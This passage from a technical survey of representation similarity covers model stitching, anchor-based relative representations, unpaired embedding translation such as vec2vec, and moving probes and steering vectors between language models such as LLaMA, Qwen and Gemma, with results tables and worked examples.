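The same happened with larger networks, though not at every layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four pairs. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and Stylized ImageNet is a version of it with misleading textures, which push a network to rely on shape.

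| Sender | Receiver | Cut before block 1 | Cut before block 3 | Cut before the last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet network | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet network | 58.4 | 61.5 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet network | 10.6 | 17.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong network | 15.4 | 25.0 | 88.4 | 78.0 |

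Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching mostly detects whether activations form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise around each cluster in the digit experiment, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the failure of the Stylized ImageNet network as a sender, because that network is much less accurate to begin with.

The 88.4% in the birdsong result mostly reflects how well the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that when only a linear output layer of B remains after the cut, the best possible stitching error equals A's own best error. This is because a linear stitching layer followed by a linear output layer is just another linear layer, which can be trained freely. The stitched network did worse than the receiver alone at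 the cuts that kept more of the birdsong network.

A defender of stitching could also object that most of these experiments trained the stitching layer differently. Bansal and colleagues trained it on the task that B had learned, whereas Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they often trained it on something else. Their noise result still shows that a low penalty can arise without shared information, so researchers need other evidence to rule that out. It doesn't show that two ordinary networks with a low penalty represent different things.

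### Matching activations directly

One response is direct matching, which trains the stitching layer s to match B's activations instead of training it on labels. If a(x) and b(x) are A's and B's activations for an input x, researchers choose the s that minimizes the average of |s(a(x)) − b(x)|². They run B's late layers only afterwards, to see how well the result works. Training therefore doesn't reward abnormal activations for leading to the right answer.

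In Balogh and Jelasity's tests, direct matching always rated a layer as most similar to itself. When it rated two layers as highly similar, the stitched activations were also normal according to the detector. Direct matching was less successful at pairing layers across separately trained networks. For the first type of network, it found the right counterpart 66% of the time, compared with 35% for training on labels. For vision transformers, the figures were 12% and 10%, and guessing among the 12 layers would give about 8%.

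Insulla and colleagues prove that a close match guarantees a working stitch. Let R be B's average squared error on the task, and let M be the average squared mismatch that remains after the best linear map from A's activations to B's. Let κ limit how much B's late layers can magnify a difference between two activations. Their bound on the stitched network's error R<sub>stitch</sub> can be written as

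√R<sub>stitch</sub> ≤ √R + κ√M.

If R = 0.04, M = 0.01 and κ = 2, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so the stitched error is at most 0.16. If κ = 10, the limit rises to 1.44, which is too loose to be very useful. M is small when the two networks' activations are well aligned, by a measure closely related to kernel alignment. But Insulla and colleagues point out that a stitch can work even when the activations are poorly aligned, and the clustered noise is an extreme case of this.

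The factor κ also causes problems in practice. Mai and colleagues found that direct matching reduced the mismatch at the cut to around 0.001, but the mismatch grew much larger by the end of the network, especially when the cut was early. Csiszárik and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at several layers under direct matching, even where training on labels gave good results. Direct matching weights all differences equally, including those that don't affect the output of B's late layers.

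Mai and colleagues therefore first match activations near the end of B instead of at the cut, and then train on labels. With a cut after layer 2 of 24, stitching DINOv2 into SigLIP 2 by training on labels alone scored 25.1% on the satellite photographs. Matching the final activations first raised the score to 51.7%. Both runs used the same networks, so the low score reflected poor training of the stitching layer, which makes a failed stitch weak evidence that two networks differ.

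### Testing what each network ignores

Direct matching still can't reliably separate networks that rely on different clues. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes and another on copies with an added coloured pixel that gave away the class. The second network did little better than chance without the pixels, so it had hardly learned to recognize the objects. Yet at late layers, both direct matching and training on labels made the two networks look very similar.

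This happens because the clues always occur together in the training images, as in the lesson where every striped thing was a zebra, so a stitching layer can convert one into the other. Athanasiadis and colleagues automatically produce images in which the clues come apart:

1. They take a training image and record A's activation at the cut.
2. Starting from random noise, they adjust a second image until it gives A nearly the same activation. Such an image is a model metamer, and it may look nothing like the original.
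3. They train the stitching layer on these metamers, using B's own responses to them as the targets.
4. They test the stitched network on normal images and measure how closely its answers agree with B's.

If A recognizes cat pictures by a red pixel, a metamer of a cat picture must contain that pixel but need not look like a cat. If it doesn't, B's response to it will have little to do with cats. The stitching layer learns to convert A's "cat" activation into that response, so it does badly on real photographs. If A and B ignore the same features, B responds to the metamer much as it would to the original picture, and the stitching layer learns a conversion that works on real photographs too.

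With this method, the agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary network quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper, but it fell less for a network that differed from B only in its initialization. When the researchers added telltale pixels that were new to both networks, ordinary stitching layers learned to use them, but those trained on metamers mostly did not. To check the metamers, they also trained stitching layers on them with the true labels. These layers behaved much like ordinary ones, so the metamers still carried the class information that A uses.

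The approach may instead understate how similar two networks are. Networks that weren't trained to resist misleading inputs tend to ignore different things, even when they learned from the same data. Two such networks may therefore respond differently to metamers, which are very unusual images, while relying on much the same features of real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks trained to resist misleading inputs were more alike than the others. They also acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard for how similar two networks are, and they tested only image classifiers.

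### From whole layers to single concepts

Even a trustworthy stitching result applies to a whole layer rather than a single concept, because the stitching layer carries over everything in A's activation and the penalty measures the effect on the whole task. Suppose B recognizes zebras partly by their stripes, while A doesn't represent stripes but responds to manes and hooves. The stitched network may still answer "zebra". If stripes decide the answer for only 1 test image in 100, losing the concept adds at most 1 point to the penalty, well within the 3 points that Bansal and colleagues count as close. A large penalty wouldn't identify the missing concept either.

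Researchers can get closer to a single concept by using a linear map to carry one concept vector between networks, or by exchanging only part of an activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, takes the second approach. In the main experiments, small networks read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols, so they have to keep a count. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the count into a few known positions. It then moves only those positions from one network to the other:

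h<sub>new</sub> = Q<sub>B</sub><sup>−1</sup>[(I − D)Q<sub>B</sub>h<sub>B</sub> + DQ<sub>A</sub>h<sub>A</sub>]

h<sub>A</sub> and h<sub>B</sub> are the activations, Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>B</sub> are the rotations (with scaling allowed), and I is the identity matrix. D keeps the chosen positions and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the rotated activations are (5, 8, 1) for A and (2, 4, 7) for B, with the count in the first position. Replacing B's count with A's gives (5, 4, 7), which Q<sub>B</sub><sup>−1</sup> turns back into an ordinary activation for B. If the two networks store the count in the same way, B should produce five responses instead of two. The exchange also has to work from B to A and within each network, and Grant reports the worst result across all these directions.

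Exchanging only the relevant part of the activation is a stricter test than stitching. Grant found that ordinary stitching worked almost perfectly with a map limited to two dimensions, while the exchange needed about four. Stitching replaces B's whole activation, so the map only has to produce one activation for each answer that makes B give that answer. Stitching can also use parts of A's activation that don't affect A's behaviour.

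The stricter test revealed differences between networks trained on different tasks. Some networks had learned to give the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and others to round the count to the nearest multiple of 3. A single number accounted well for the behaviour of each kind of network. But exchanging that number with a network trained on plain counting worked less well than exchanging it between two plain counters, which suggests that the networks encode numbers differently depending on the task.

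To run the exchange, Grant had to specify the concept in advance and know how changing it should alter the output. That is easy when the concept is a count, but if the concept had no name, a researcher wouldn't know what output to expect.

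## Describing inputs by their similarity to shared examples

Stitching layers and Grant's exchange both require researchers to train a map, which can itself affect the result. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid this by describing each input by how similar its activation is to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Researchers give both networks the same anchors, so they can compare the two descriptions directly, even if the layers have different numbers of units. The idea builds on a 2015 blog post by Christopher Olah, whom Moschella and colleagues credit with first noticing that the distances between inputs are similar in separately trained networks.

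### Coordinates made of similarities

The method takes three steps:

1. Choose k anchors, a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>k</sub>, and record the activation e(a<sub>i</sub>) that the network produces for each.
2. Record the activation e(x) for a new input x.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between e(x) and each anchor's activation, and list the results.

The list is the input's relative representation:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a<sub>1</sub>)), …, cos(e(x), e(a<sub>k</sub>))), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|).

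Here |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if two activations point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a layer has two units, and an input with activation (3, 4) is compared with three anchors. The activation has length 5, so its similarity to the anchor at (1, 0) is (3×1 + 4×0) / (5×1) = 0.6. The table shows what happens when a second network has a changed copy of the same space.

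| Change to the space | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.60, 0.80, 0.96) |
| Rotate by a quarter turn | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80, 0.96) |
| Double the first number | (6, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (8, 3) | (0.83, 0.55, 0.97) |
| Add 1 to the first number | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (0.71, 1.00, 0.97) |

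Rotation changes every activation but leaves the cosines unchanged. Stretching one axis makes the input, which had looked closer to anchor 2, look closer to anchor 1. The next layer's weights could cancel the stretch, so two networks may behave identically and still have different relative representations.

Moschella and colleagues assume that retraining a network mostly rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales its activations, none of which changes the cosines between them. A shift, as in the last row, does change them, but the researchers point out that many networks contain a step that centres the activations, which would remove the shift.

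### Connecting networks without a trained map

Moschella and colleagues first compared FastText and Word2Vec, two systems that represent English words as lists of numbers and were trained on different texts. Across 20,000 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two lists was 0.01. Describing each word by its similarity to 300 random anchor words raised the average to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other system was then usually the same word.

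They then connected an encoder (the part of a network that produces the activations) to a decoder (the part that turns them into an answer) from a different training run. Because the decoder is trained on relative representations, it can accept them from any encoder that uses the same anchors, without further training.

The first row below gives the average error in reconstructing images, where lower is better. The other rows give F1 scores, which measure accuracy and have a maximum of 100.

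| Encoder and decoder | Decoder with its own encoder | Joined by raw activations | Joined by relative representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two image compressors, different initializations | 2.78 | 100.56 | 8.16 |
| Spanish encoder, English decoder, judging product reviews | 90.06 | 43.67 | 82.78 |
| Japanese encoder, English decoder, same task | 90.06 | 48.72 | 65.72 |
| Two vision transformers, ImageNet photographs | 78.86 | 0.07 | 44.72 |

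These 2022 results were the first successes of their kind, though the drop in the last row is large. Across all twelve pairings of different image networks on ImageNet, decoders scored 31 to 62 with another network's encoder, compared with 73 to 82 with their own.

The classification results may partly reflect well-separated clusters, since high similarity to the cat anchors could be enough to identify a cat. Smith and colleagues found the same problem with trained stitching layers. The image compressors are better evidence because their decoder has to rebuild the particular picture rather than name its class. But those networks also had the same design and training data.

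### Choosing the anchors

With too few anchors, different inputs can get the same similarity scores. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the single anchor (1, 0). A layer with d units needs d anchors pointing in independent directions to determine the direction of every activation, and adding more anchors doesn't recover an activation's length.

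When Moschella and colleagues kept an image encoder fixed, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. When they trained the encoder along with the decoder, more anchors didn't always help, and some runs collapsed. Only one of their image networks had more units than there were anchors, and decoders trained on that network lost the most accuracy when joined to other encoders.

The choice of anchors mattered less than one might expect. For the word systems, random words did about as well as words chosen to be far apart or near the centres of clusters. For the product reviews, the anchors were either machine-translated reviews or matching sentences from Wikipedia, a very different kind of text. The Spanish encoder scored 82.78 with the translated reviews and 78.53 with the Wikipedia sentences.

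For a particular concept, though, the choice of anchors could matter a great deal. Suppose the third number in a layer is positive for striped things and negative for plain ones, and the only anchors are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activations (1, 1, 1) for a striped thing and (1, 1, −1) for a plain one then have identical relative representations. This problem is especially likely with an unnamed concept, because nobody knows which anchors would reveal it.

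Using anchors also requires inputs that have already been matched across the two networks. This is trivial when both can process the same photograph. When one reads Spanish and the other English, each anchor is a text paired with its translation. The experiments therefore show that two networks arrange other inputs similarly around the matched pairs, but not that this arrangement would be enough to find the pairs, which is the harder problem that Goldstone and Rogosky designed their program to solve.

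### Using anchors as a dictionary

Most existing decoders take raw activations as input, so they can't use relative representations. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, instead use the anchors to compute a direct translation from one activation space to the other. This is direct matching with the anchors as the only data. They choose the matrix R that brings the first network's anchor activations closest to the second's.

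In the example above, R has to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Only a quarter turn does this, and it correctly sends the new input from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). If R may only rotate and reflect, we can compute it with standard algebra, without gradual training. A less restricted R could also handle the stretched copy.

Maiorca and colleagues tested several kinds of map on pairs of image networks, using linear classifiers as decoders. The table gives their average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs that each have one of 20 broad labels and one of 100 narrow ones.

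| Method | 20 broad classes | 100 narrow classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with its own encoder | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Relative representations | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Rotation or reflection only | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Any linear map plus a shift | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Direct translation did far better than relative representations, especially on the narrow classes. The less constrained map did no better than a rotation, which supports the original assumption for these networks. But for image compressors, a linear map plus a shift matched the target activations more closely than a rotation did, so those networks differ by more than a rotation.

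The same method can connect text to images. The team used news stories with pictures, and took 2,000 of these pairs as anchors. Some classifiers trained on the pictures did better on translated text than on the pictures themselves, presumably because a story's text contains more information about its topic than its photograph does. However, *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) found that this kind of translation had limited success between networks for three-dimensional shapes and networks for text.

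Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, question whether networks differ in one typical way. They built relative representations from four measures: cosine similarity and three kinds of distance. Ordinary distance, for example, is unaffected by the shift in the earlier table but changes under uniform rescaling. The measure that made two networks look most alike varied with the networks' design, the data and the task, even when the networks differed only in their initialization.

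Cannistraci and colleagues therefore gave the decoder all four measures at once. On Cora, a dataset of linked documents, accuracy after joining was 0.53 with the cosine alone, at most 0.27 with any one of the distances, and 0.77 with the combination. But for one pair of image networks, the cosine alone reached 0.50, while two ways of combining the measures reached only 0.45 and 0.17. The second way rose to 0.75 after they retrained the part that weighs the measures, but this meant training the connection again. Stretching the representations unevenly can also change any of the four measures.

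Maiorca, a member of the group, later brought fourteen such pieces of work together in a doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026). Maiorca argues that they all depend on correspondence, meaning knowledge of which items in two systems refer to the same thing. Some methods use this knowledge to put each network separately into shared coordinates, as relative representations do, and others use it to build a direct map between networks. The thesis also covers ways to extend a small set of known pairs or discover pairs from unmatched samples, so a person doesn't have to supply every pair.

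### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate activations between networks without paired examples. They worked with networks that turn a whole text into a single activation, which search engines use to find related documents. For security reasons, they wanted to know whether someone who stole a database of these activations could learn what the documents said without access to the network that produced them.

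Their method, vec2vec, takes activations of one set of texts from network A and of a different set from network B. It trains a translator that passes both kinds of activation through a shared space. The training penalizes four things:

- translated activations that another network can tell apart from genuine ones
- activations that change when they enter the shared space and return to their own
- activations that change on a round trip to the other network's space and back
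- changes in how similar two texts are to each other

The last penalty rules out most distortions but still allows a wrong rotation. The first penalty can rule out wrong rotations if the texts are spread unevenly enough that only one rotation makes the two collections overlap.

The team trained each translator on a million passages per network, drawn from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then translated a new text's activation and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates in the other network's space belonged to the same text. For networks built on different base models, it did in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with roughly 0% without translation. For networks built on the same base model, the rate was close to 100% with or without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence about the method.

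The results were weaker further from the training data. One pair that scored 91% on the original kind of text scored 95% on tweets but 12% on medical records. Translations into the space of CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, found the right match at most 35% of the time.

Training was also unreliable. For a pair of unrelated networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. Jha and colleagues therefore report the best of several runs. Someone who really had no paired examples would need another way to recognize a good run.

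Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticizes the method as expensive and unstable, and shows that a linear map does the job as well or better. The trick is to manufacture anchors:

1. Sort each network's activations into 20 clusters.
2. Compute the similarities between cluster centres within each network, and find the pairing of clusters that best lines up the two sets of similarities.
3. Use the paired centres as anchors, and give every text a relative representation.
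4. Repeat this 30 times and combine the results, so that a few bad pairings do little harm.
5. Pair each text with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other network, fit a rotation to these rough pairs, and refine it.

This takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and uses 60,000 texts, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor and uses two million texts. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% for every pair of networks, including one for which vec2vec reached only 82%. For one pair, the method sometimes settled on a worse solution, with about 90% accuracy, and Dar had to use 30 clusters for that pair.

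So the relations within each network can be enough to find the correspondence, at least for these networks. But both methods benefited from using two sets of texts from the same collection. The sets didn't overlap, but they covered the same topics in the same proportions. If one set contained medical records and the other contained tweets, their clusters might have no proper counterparts.

### Locating a single concept

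A researcher can describe an unnamed concept by the relative representation of its prototype, which shows which anchors the prototype resembles in each network. If the two patterns agree, both networks place the prototype in much the same position among the examples. But the agreement may have little to do with the concept, because cosine similarity compares whole activations.

For example, suppose an input and an anchor both have activations of length 10, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. If both also contain a concept that adds 1 in a direction nothing else uses, the similarity becomes 61/101, or about 0.604. Two networks could therefore have nearly the same similarities even when only one of them has the concept.

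Accurate translation of whole texts leaves room for the same kind of loss. Dar's translated activations had an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the true ones, after subtracting the average activation. At those values, the best rescaled translation accounts for about a quarter to a half of the true activation's squared length. This was enough to pick the right text from 8,192, but a concept could easily be in the part that went missing. (Subtracting the average makes these figures lower than they would otherwise be.)

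Jha and colleagues came closer to testing individual concepts when they translated one network's activations for medical records into a second network's space and compared them with 2,673 disease descriptions there. They counted a success if at least one of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. Between networks with different base models, the success rate was 9% to 36% with translation and 3% to 20% without it. When the same network processed both records and descriptions, the rate was 76% to 100%. Translation preserved even diseases absent from its training texts, such as alveolar periostitis, which the researchers take as evidence of a universal space. But the much lower success rates for translated records than for records processed by the same network as the descriptions suggest that much of the detail about particular diseases was lost.

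Even a perfect match wouldn't show that either network uses the concept, because relative representations, like probes, depend only on the activations at one layer. Joining an encoder to a decoder tests whether the decoder can use the encoder's activations, but in the classification experiments the decoder was usually a classifier the researchers had added, not the rest of the original network.

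## Moving a concept vector from one model to another

Comparing whole activations can miss a single concept. A more direct test is to translate the concept vector into the second model's activation space and check whether it still works there as a probe or steering vector.

### Fitting a map on neutral text

To translate vectors from model A to model B, researchers fit a linear map by direct matching, as they can for a stitching layer, using ordinary text that both models process. The map consists of a matrix M and a shift b, with h<sub>B</sub> ≈ Mh<sub>A</sub> + b. Sadeghi and Becker choose M and b to minimize

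Σ|h<sub>B</sub> − Mh<sub>A</sub> − b|² + α|M|²,

where the sum runs over the passages and |M|² is the sum of the squares of M's entries. The second term keeps those entries small. Without it, the map could fit accidents of the sample, because M has millions of entries and Sadeghi and Becker had only 12,800 short texts from Wikipedia.

The text used to fit the map is neutral, meaning nobody chose or labeled it for the concept. If researchers fitted the map on true and false statements instead, it could learn to link the two models' responses to truth, and a truthfulness vector would then transfer partly because of how they built the map. With neutral text, the vector works in B only if the map links the directions that the two models use to represent truthfulness.

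A map from model A to model B will turn any vector in A into some vector in B, even a random vector or one for a concept that B lacks. Showing that the concept transferred therefore requires testing the mapped vector in B.

### Why steering vectors and probes need different rules

A steering vector is a change to an activation. If A's activation moves from h to h + δ, the corresponding activation in B moves from Mh + b to M(h + δ) + b. The shift cancels and the difference is Mδ, so a steering vector goes through the forward map:

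δ<sub>B</sub> = M<sub>A→B</sub> δ<sub>A</sub>.

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w·h<sub>A</sub>. To compute that score from B's activation, one first has to estimate A's activation using a reverse map, h<sub>A</sub> ≈ M<sub>B→A</sub>h<sub>B</sub> + c. Putting this into the score gives w·(M<sub>B→A</sub>h<sub>B</sub>) + w·c. The last term is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which inputs score higher, and the rest is the score from a new probe:

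w<sub>B</sub> = M<sub>B→A</sub><sup>T</sup> w<sub>A</sub>.

The T stands for the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

Suppose B's activations are copies of A's with the first number doubled and the second halved. For steering, the vector (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 0.5) in B. The reverse map halves the first number and doubles the second, so the same vector becomes (0.5, 2) as a probe. Two inputs with activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) in A both score 7 with the probe (1, 1). In B, their activations are (6, 2) and (8, 1.5). The probe (0.5, 2) still gives both a score of 7, while the steering vector (2, 0.5) would give them 13 and 16.75. Steering with the probe vector also fails, because adding (0.5, 2) in B has the effect of adding (0.25, 4) in A, which is nearly all along the second axis, instead of (1, 1).

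If B's space is only a rotated copy of A's, the two rules give the same vector, because the transpose of a rotation is also its inverse. Otherwise the choice of rule matters a great deal. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker moved into the language model Gemma with the probe rule kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes, while those moved with the steering rule kept at most 17%.

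Using a transferred probe is therefore the same as reconstructing A's activation from B's and applying A's original probe to the result. Like any probe, it can't show that B uses the information.

### Which features and languages transfer

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved vectors between smaller and larger models of the same family. They fitted the forward and reverse maps together on general web text, and penalized changes in activations that were mapped to the other model and back.

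Researchers have also moved whole sparse autoencoders between models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors chosen from thousands. Researchers call these vectors features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as geometry or the last comma in a list. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation, so moving it requires a separate translation rule for each direction.

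An autoencoder for GPT-2 small left 11% of the variation in that model's activations unexplained. When moved to GPT-2 medium, it left 39% of that model's variation unexplained. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since features from the smaller model can fill only as many dimensions as that model has. Still, in the Pythia family, training the larger model's autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation when it started from features moved from a smaller model than when it started from scratch.

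To see which features transferred, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the grammar but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it responded to every version of a sentence, and semantic if it responded only to some. They measured how closely each feature's contribution to predicting the next word after the move matched its contribution before. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

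Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model would lack. But they also point out that structural features are active more often, so preserving them reduces the map's average error more. The fitting method alone could therefore produce some of the difference.

The same problem affects their results on languages. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a vector from the difference between activations on that language and on English. With these vectors, they steered the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 on 163 English prompts that didn't ask for another language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for five of the 20 languages.

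| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The vector that makes the smaller model answer in Greek hardly works in the larger model. This doesn't show that the larger model lacks the concept, because it has its own vector that makes it answer in Greek. Transfer worked better for languages that were common in web text, probably because rare languages had little influence on the map between the models.

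In French, by contrast, the transferred vector did far better than the larger model's own, as it did in Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The larger model can evidently answer in French, so its own vector's poor result must come from how the researchers found or applied that vector. A model's own vector is therefore an imperfect standard, and a high ratio of transferred to native performance may only mean that the native vector was weak.

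Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues had computed them at the end of chat prompts, just after special markers that rarely appear in web text, so the map had never been fitted to such activations.

### How far a rotation is enough

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) started with a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 whose features already had written descriptions, which they call a concept atlas. They used a map limited to rotations and reflections to try to translate these features into a new model, so that they could search and steer that model without labeling its features again.

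One test compared three ways of steering a version of Llama 3.1 toward ten concepts, such as gardening and video games: vectors computed in Llama itself, vectors translated from the atlas, and random directions. Another language model judged whether each generated text expressed the concept. The score is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If 10% of texts expressed the concept without steering and 55% did with it, the improvement would be 45 of a possible 90 percentage points, for a score of 50%.

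| Layer steered | Llama's own vectors | Translated vectors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

Llama's own vectors did better than the translated ones at four of the five layers, and by 5.6 points on average over all five. The translated vectors still did far better than random ones, so much of what steers Gemma toward gardening also steers Llama toward it. But Puri and colleagues reported each method's best score across a range of steering strengths, without matching the methods on how much they otherwise disturbed the model. A translated vector might need stronger steering to reach a similar score.

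Translation by ordinary linear regression scored only 2.6 to 6.6, not far above random. In a separate test of finding matching features, regression did well with 10,000 training passages but almost completely failed with 500,000. This suggests a problem with how the regression was fitted, not that only rotations can relate two models.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared rotations with less constrained maps more carefully. Their vectors come from the model's own workings instead of from examples of a concept. For a given layer, they compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number at that layer changes slightly. They average this table over many texts to get a matrix J, and combine it with the output weights u for a word:

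v = J<sup>T</sup>u.

To a first approximation, the result is the direction at that layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce the word. Every word in the vocabulary has such a vector, so Murphy and Brostow could fit the map on pairs of vectors for the same word instead of on neutral text. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, leaving out words with the same stem as a test word.

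They judged a vector by its effects on other words as well as on its target word. Steering a model toward "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For each test word, they compared how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. Across 56 pairings of language models from different families, the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.72 in late layers, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map. When they fitted the rotation on wrongly paired words, the correlation disappeared.

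Rotated vectors even worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. An image-reading model then identified an elephant in that half only. This worked in 92% of tests across many pairs of objects. The vector also produced the new object's name 26% of the time on plain grey images, so the change didn't depend entirely on what was in the picture.

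That image model had also learned from text, so a stricter test used image classifiers trained only on photographs and class numbers. Vectors from language models raised the score of the intended class, but only by 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors did. In the other direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the vectors carried the broad category more than the particular object. Murphy and Brostow report that a rotation recovers 81% to 92% of the best linear map's effect. That is consistent with this weak transfer because the best linear map also did poorly.

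To explain why a rotation does nearly as well as a less constrained map, Murphy and Brostow point to a step in these models that divides each activation by its overall size before later layers use it. Later weights can undo a rotation of the space, but this step prevents them from undoing an uneven stretch, so the angles between a model's vectors aren't arbitrary. This explains why comparing angles is meaningful, but not why two separately trained models should have similar ones. The step also can't be the whole explanation, because replacing it in a small image classifier didn't make rotations any less successful relative to other linear maps.

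### Comparing the transfer of probes and steering vectors

Sadeghi and Becker measured both probing and steering on the same vectors and the same pairs of models, which none of the studies above did. They used three models from different families: LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). They moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to each of the other two, which gives twelve combinations.

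They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random example with the concept above a random example without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, so they subtracted 0.5 from each score before comparing a transferred probe with the receiving model's own. For example, if the model's own probe scored 0.96 and the transferred one 0.88, the transferred probe would keep 0.38/0.46, or 83%, of the above-chance performance.

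For steering, they moved the simple difference of averages. They measured how much it shifted the receiving model towards true answers over false ones or, after the start of a review, towards positive words over negative ones. As in their tests within one model, they compared vectors at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. The table gives each transferred vector's performance as a percentage of the receiving model's own.

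| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering kept less in 11 of the 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By those criteria, though, most of these results are inconclusive. Only LLaMA to Gemma on truthfulness had a strong probe result and a weak steering result. Two sentiment cases were strong on both, and the other nine had steering results between the two thresholds.

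The gap also depends on the measure. The best probes score close to perfect, where a large loss of quality barely changes the score. So Sadeghi and Becker recalculated the results using the distance between the two groups' scores relative to their spread. On this scale, probes kept only 65% to 79%, and steering kept less in 9 of the 12 cases, including all 6 for truthfulness. The 12 cases aren't independent, since each model appears in 8 of them.

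The result was clearer for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker computed its vector from questions that a model couldn't answer, and used it to make models respond that they didn't know. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance, while transferred steering kept 30% to 79% of its effect. Probes did better than steering in all six pairings on either scale.

### Why reading and changing come apart

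A good probe for a concept can give weight to numbers that don't depend on that concept. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers. The first rises when the text is more positive or more formal, and the second rises only when it is more formal. If formality raises both equally, subtracting the second from the first removes its effect, so (1, −1) is a good probe for sentiment. But making a text more positive changes only the first number, so the steering vector is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second number, as if the text had become less formal.

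Conversely, the difference of averages in Gemma is almost useless as a probe for truthfulness, with a score of 0.60, yet adding it still changes the model's answers.

This explains why the two tasks need different vectors within one model, but moving each vector by its proper rule already accounts for that. The remaining gap between models may come partly from the map. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. An error in a steering vector pushes the model in an irrelevant direction, which uses up some of the permitted disturbance. Errors may matter less for a probe, which only has to rank examples correctly.

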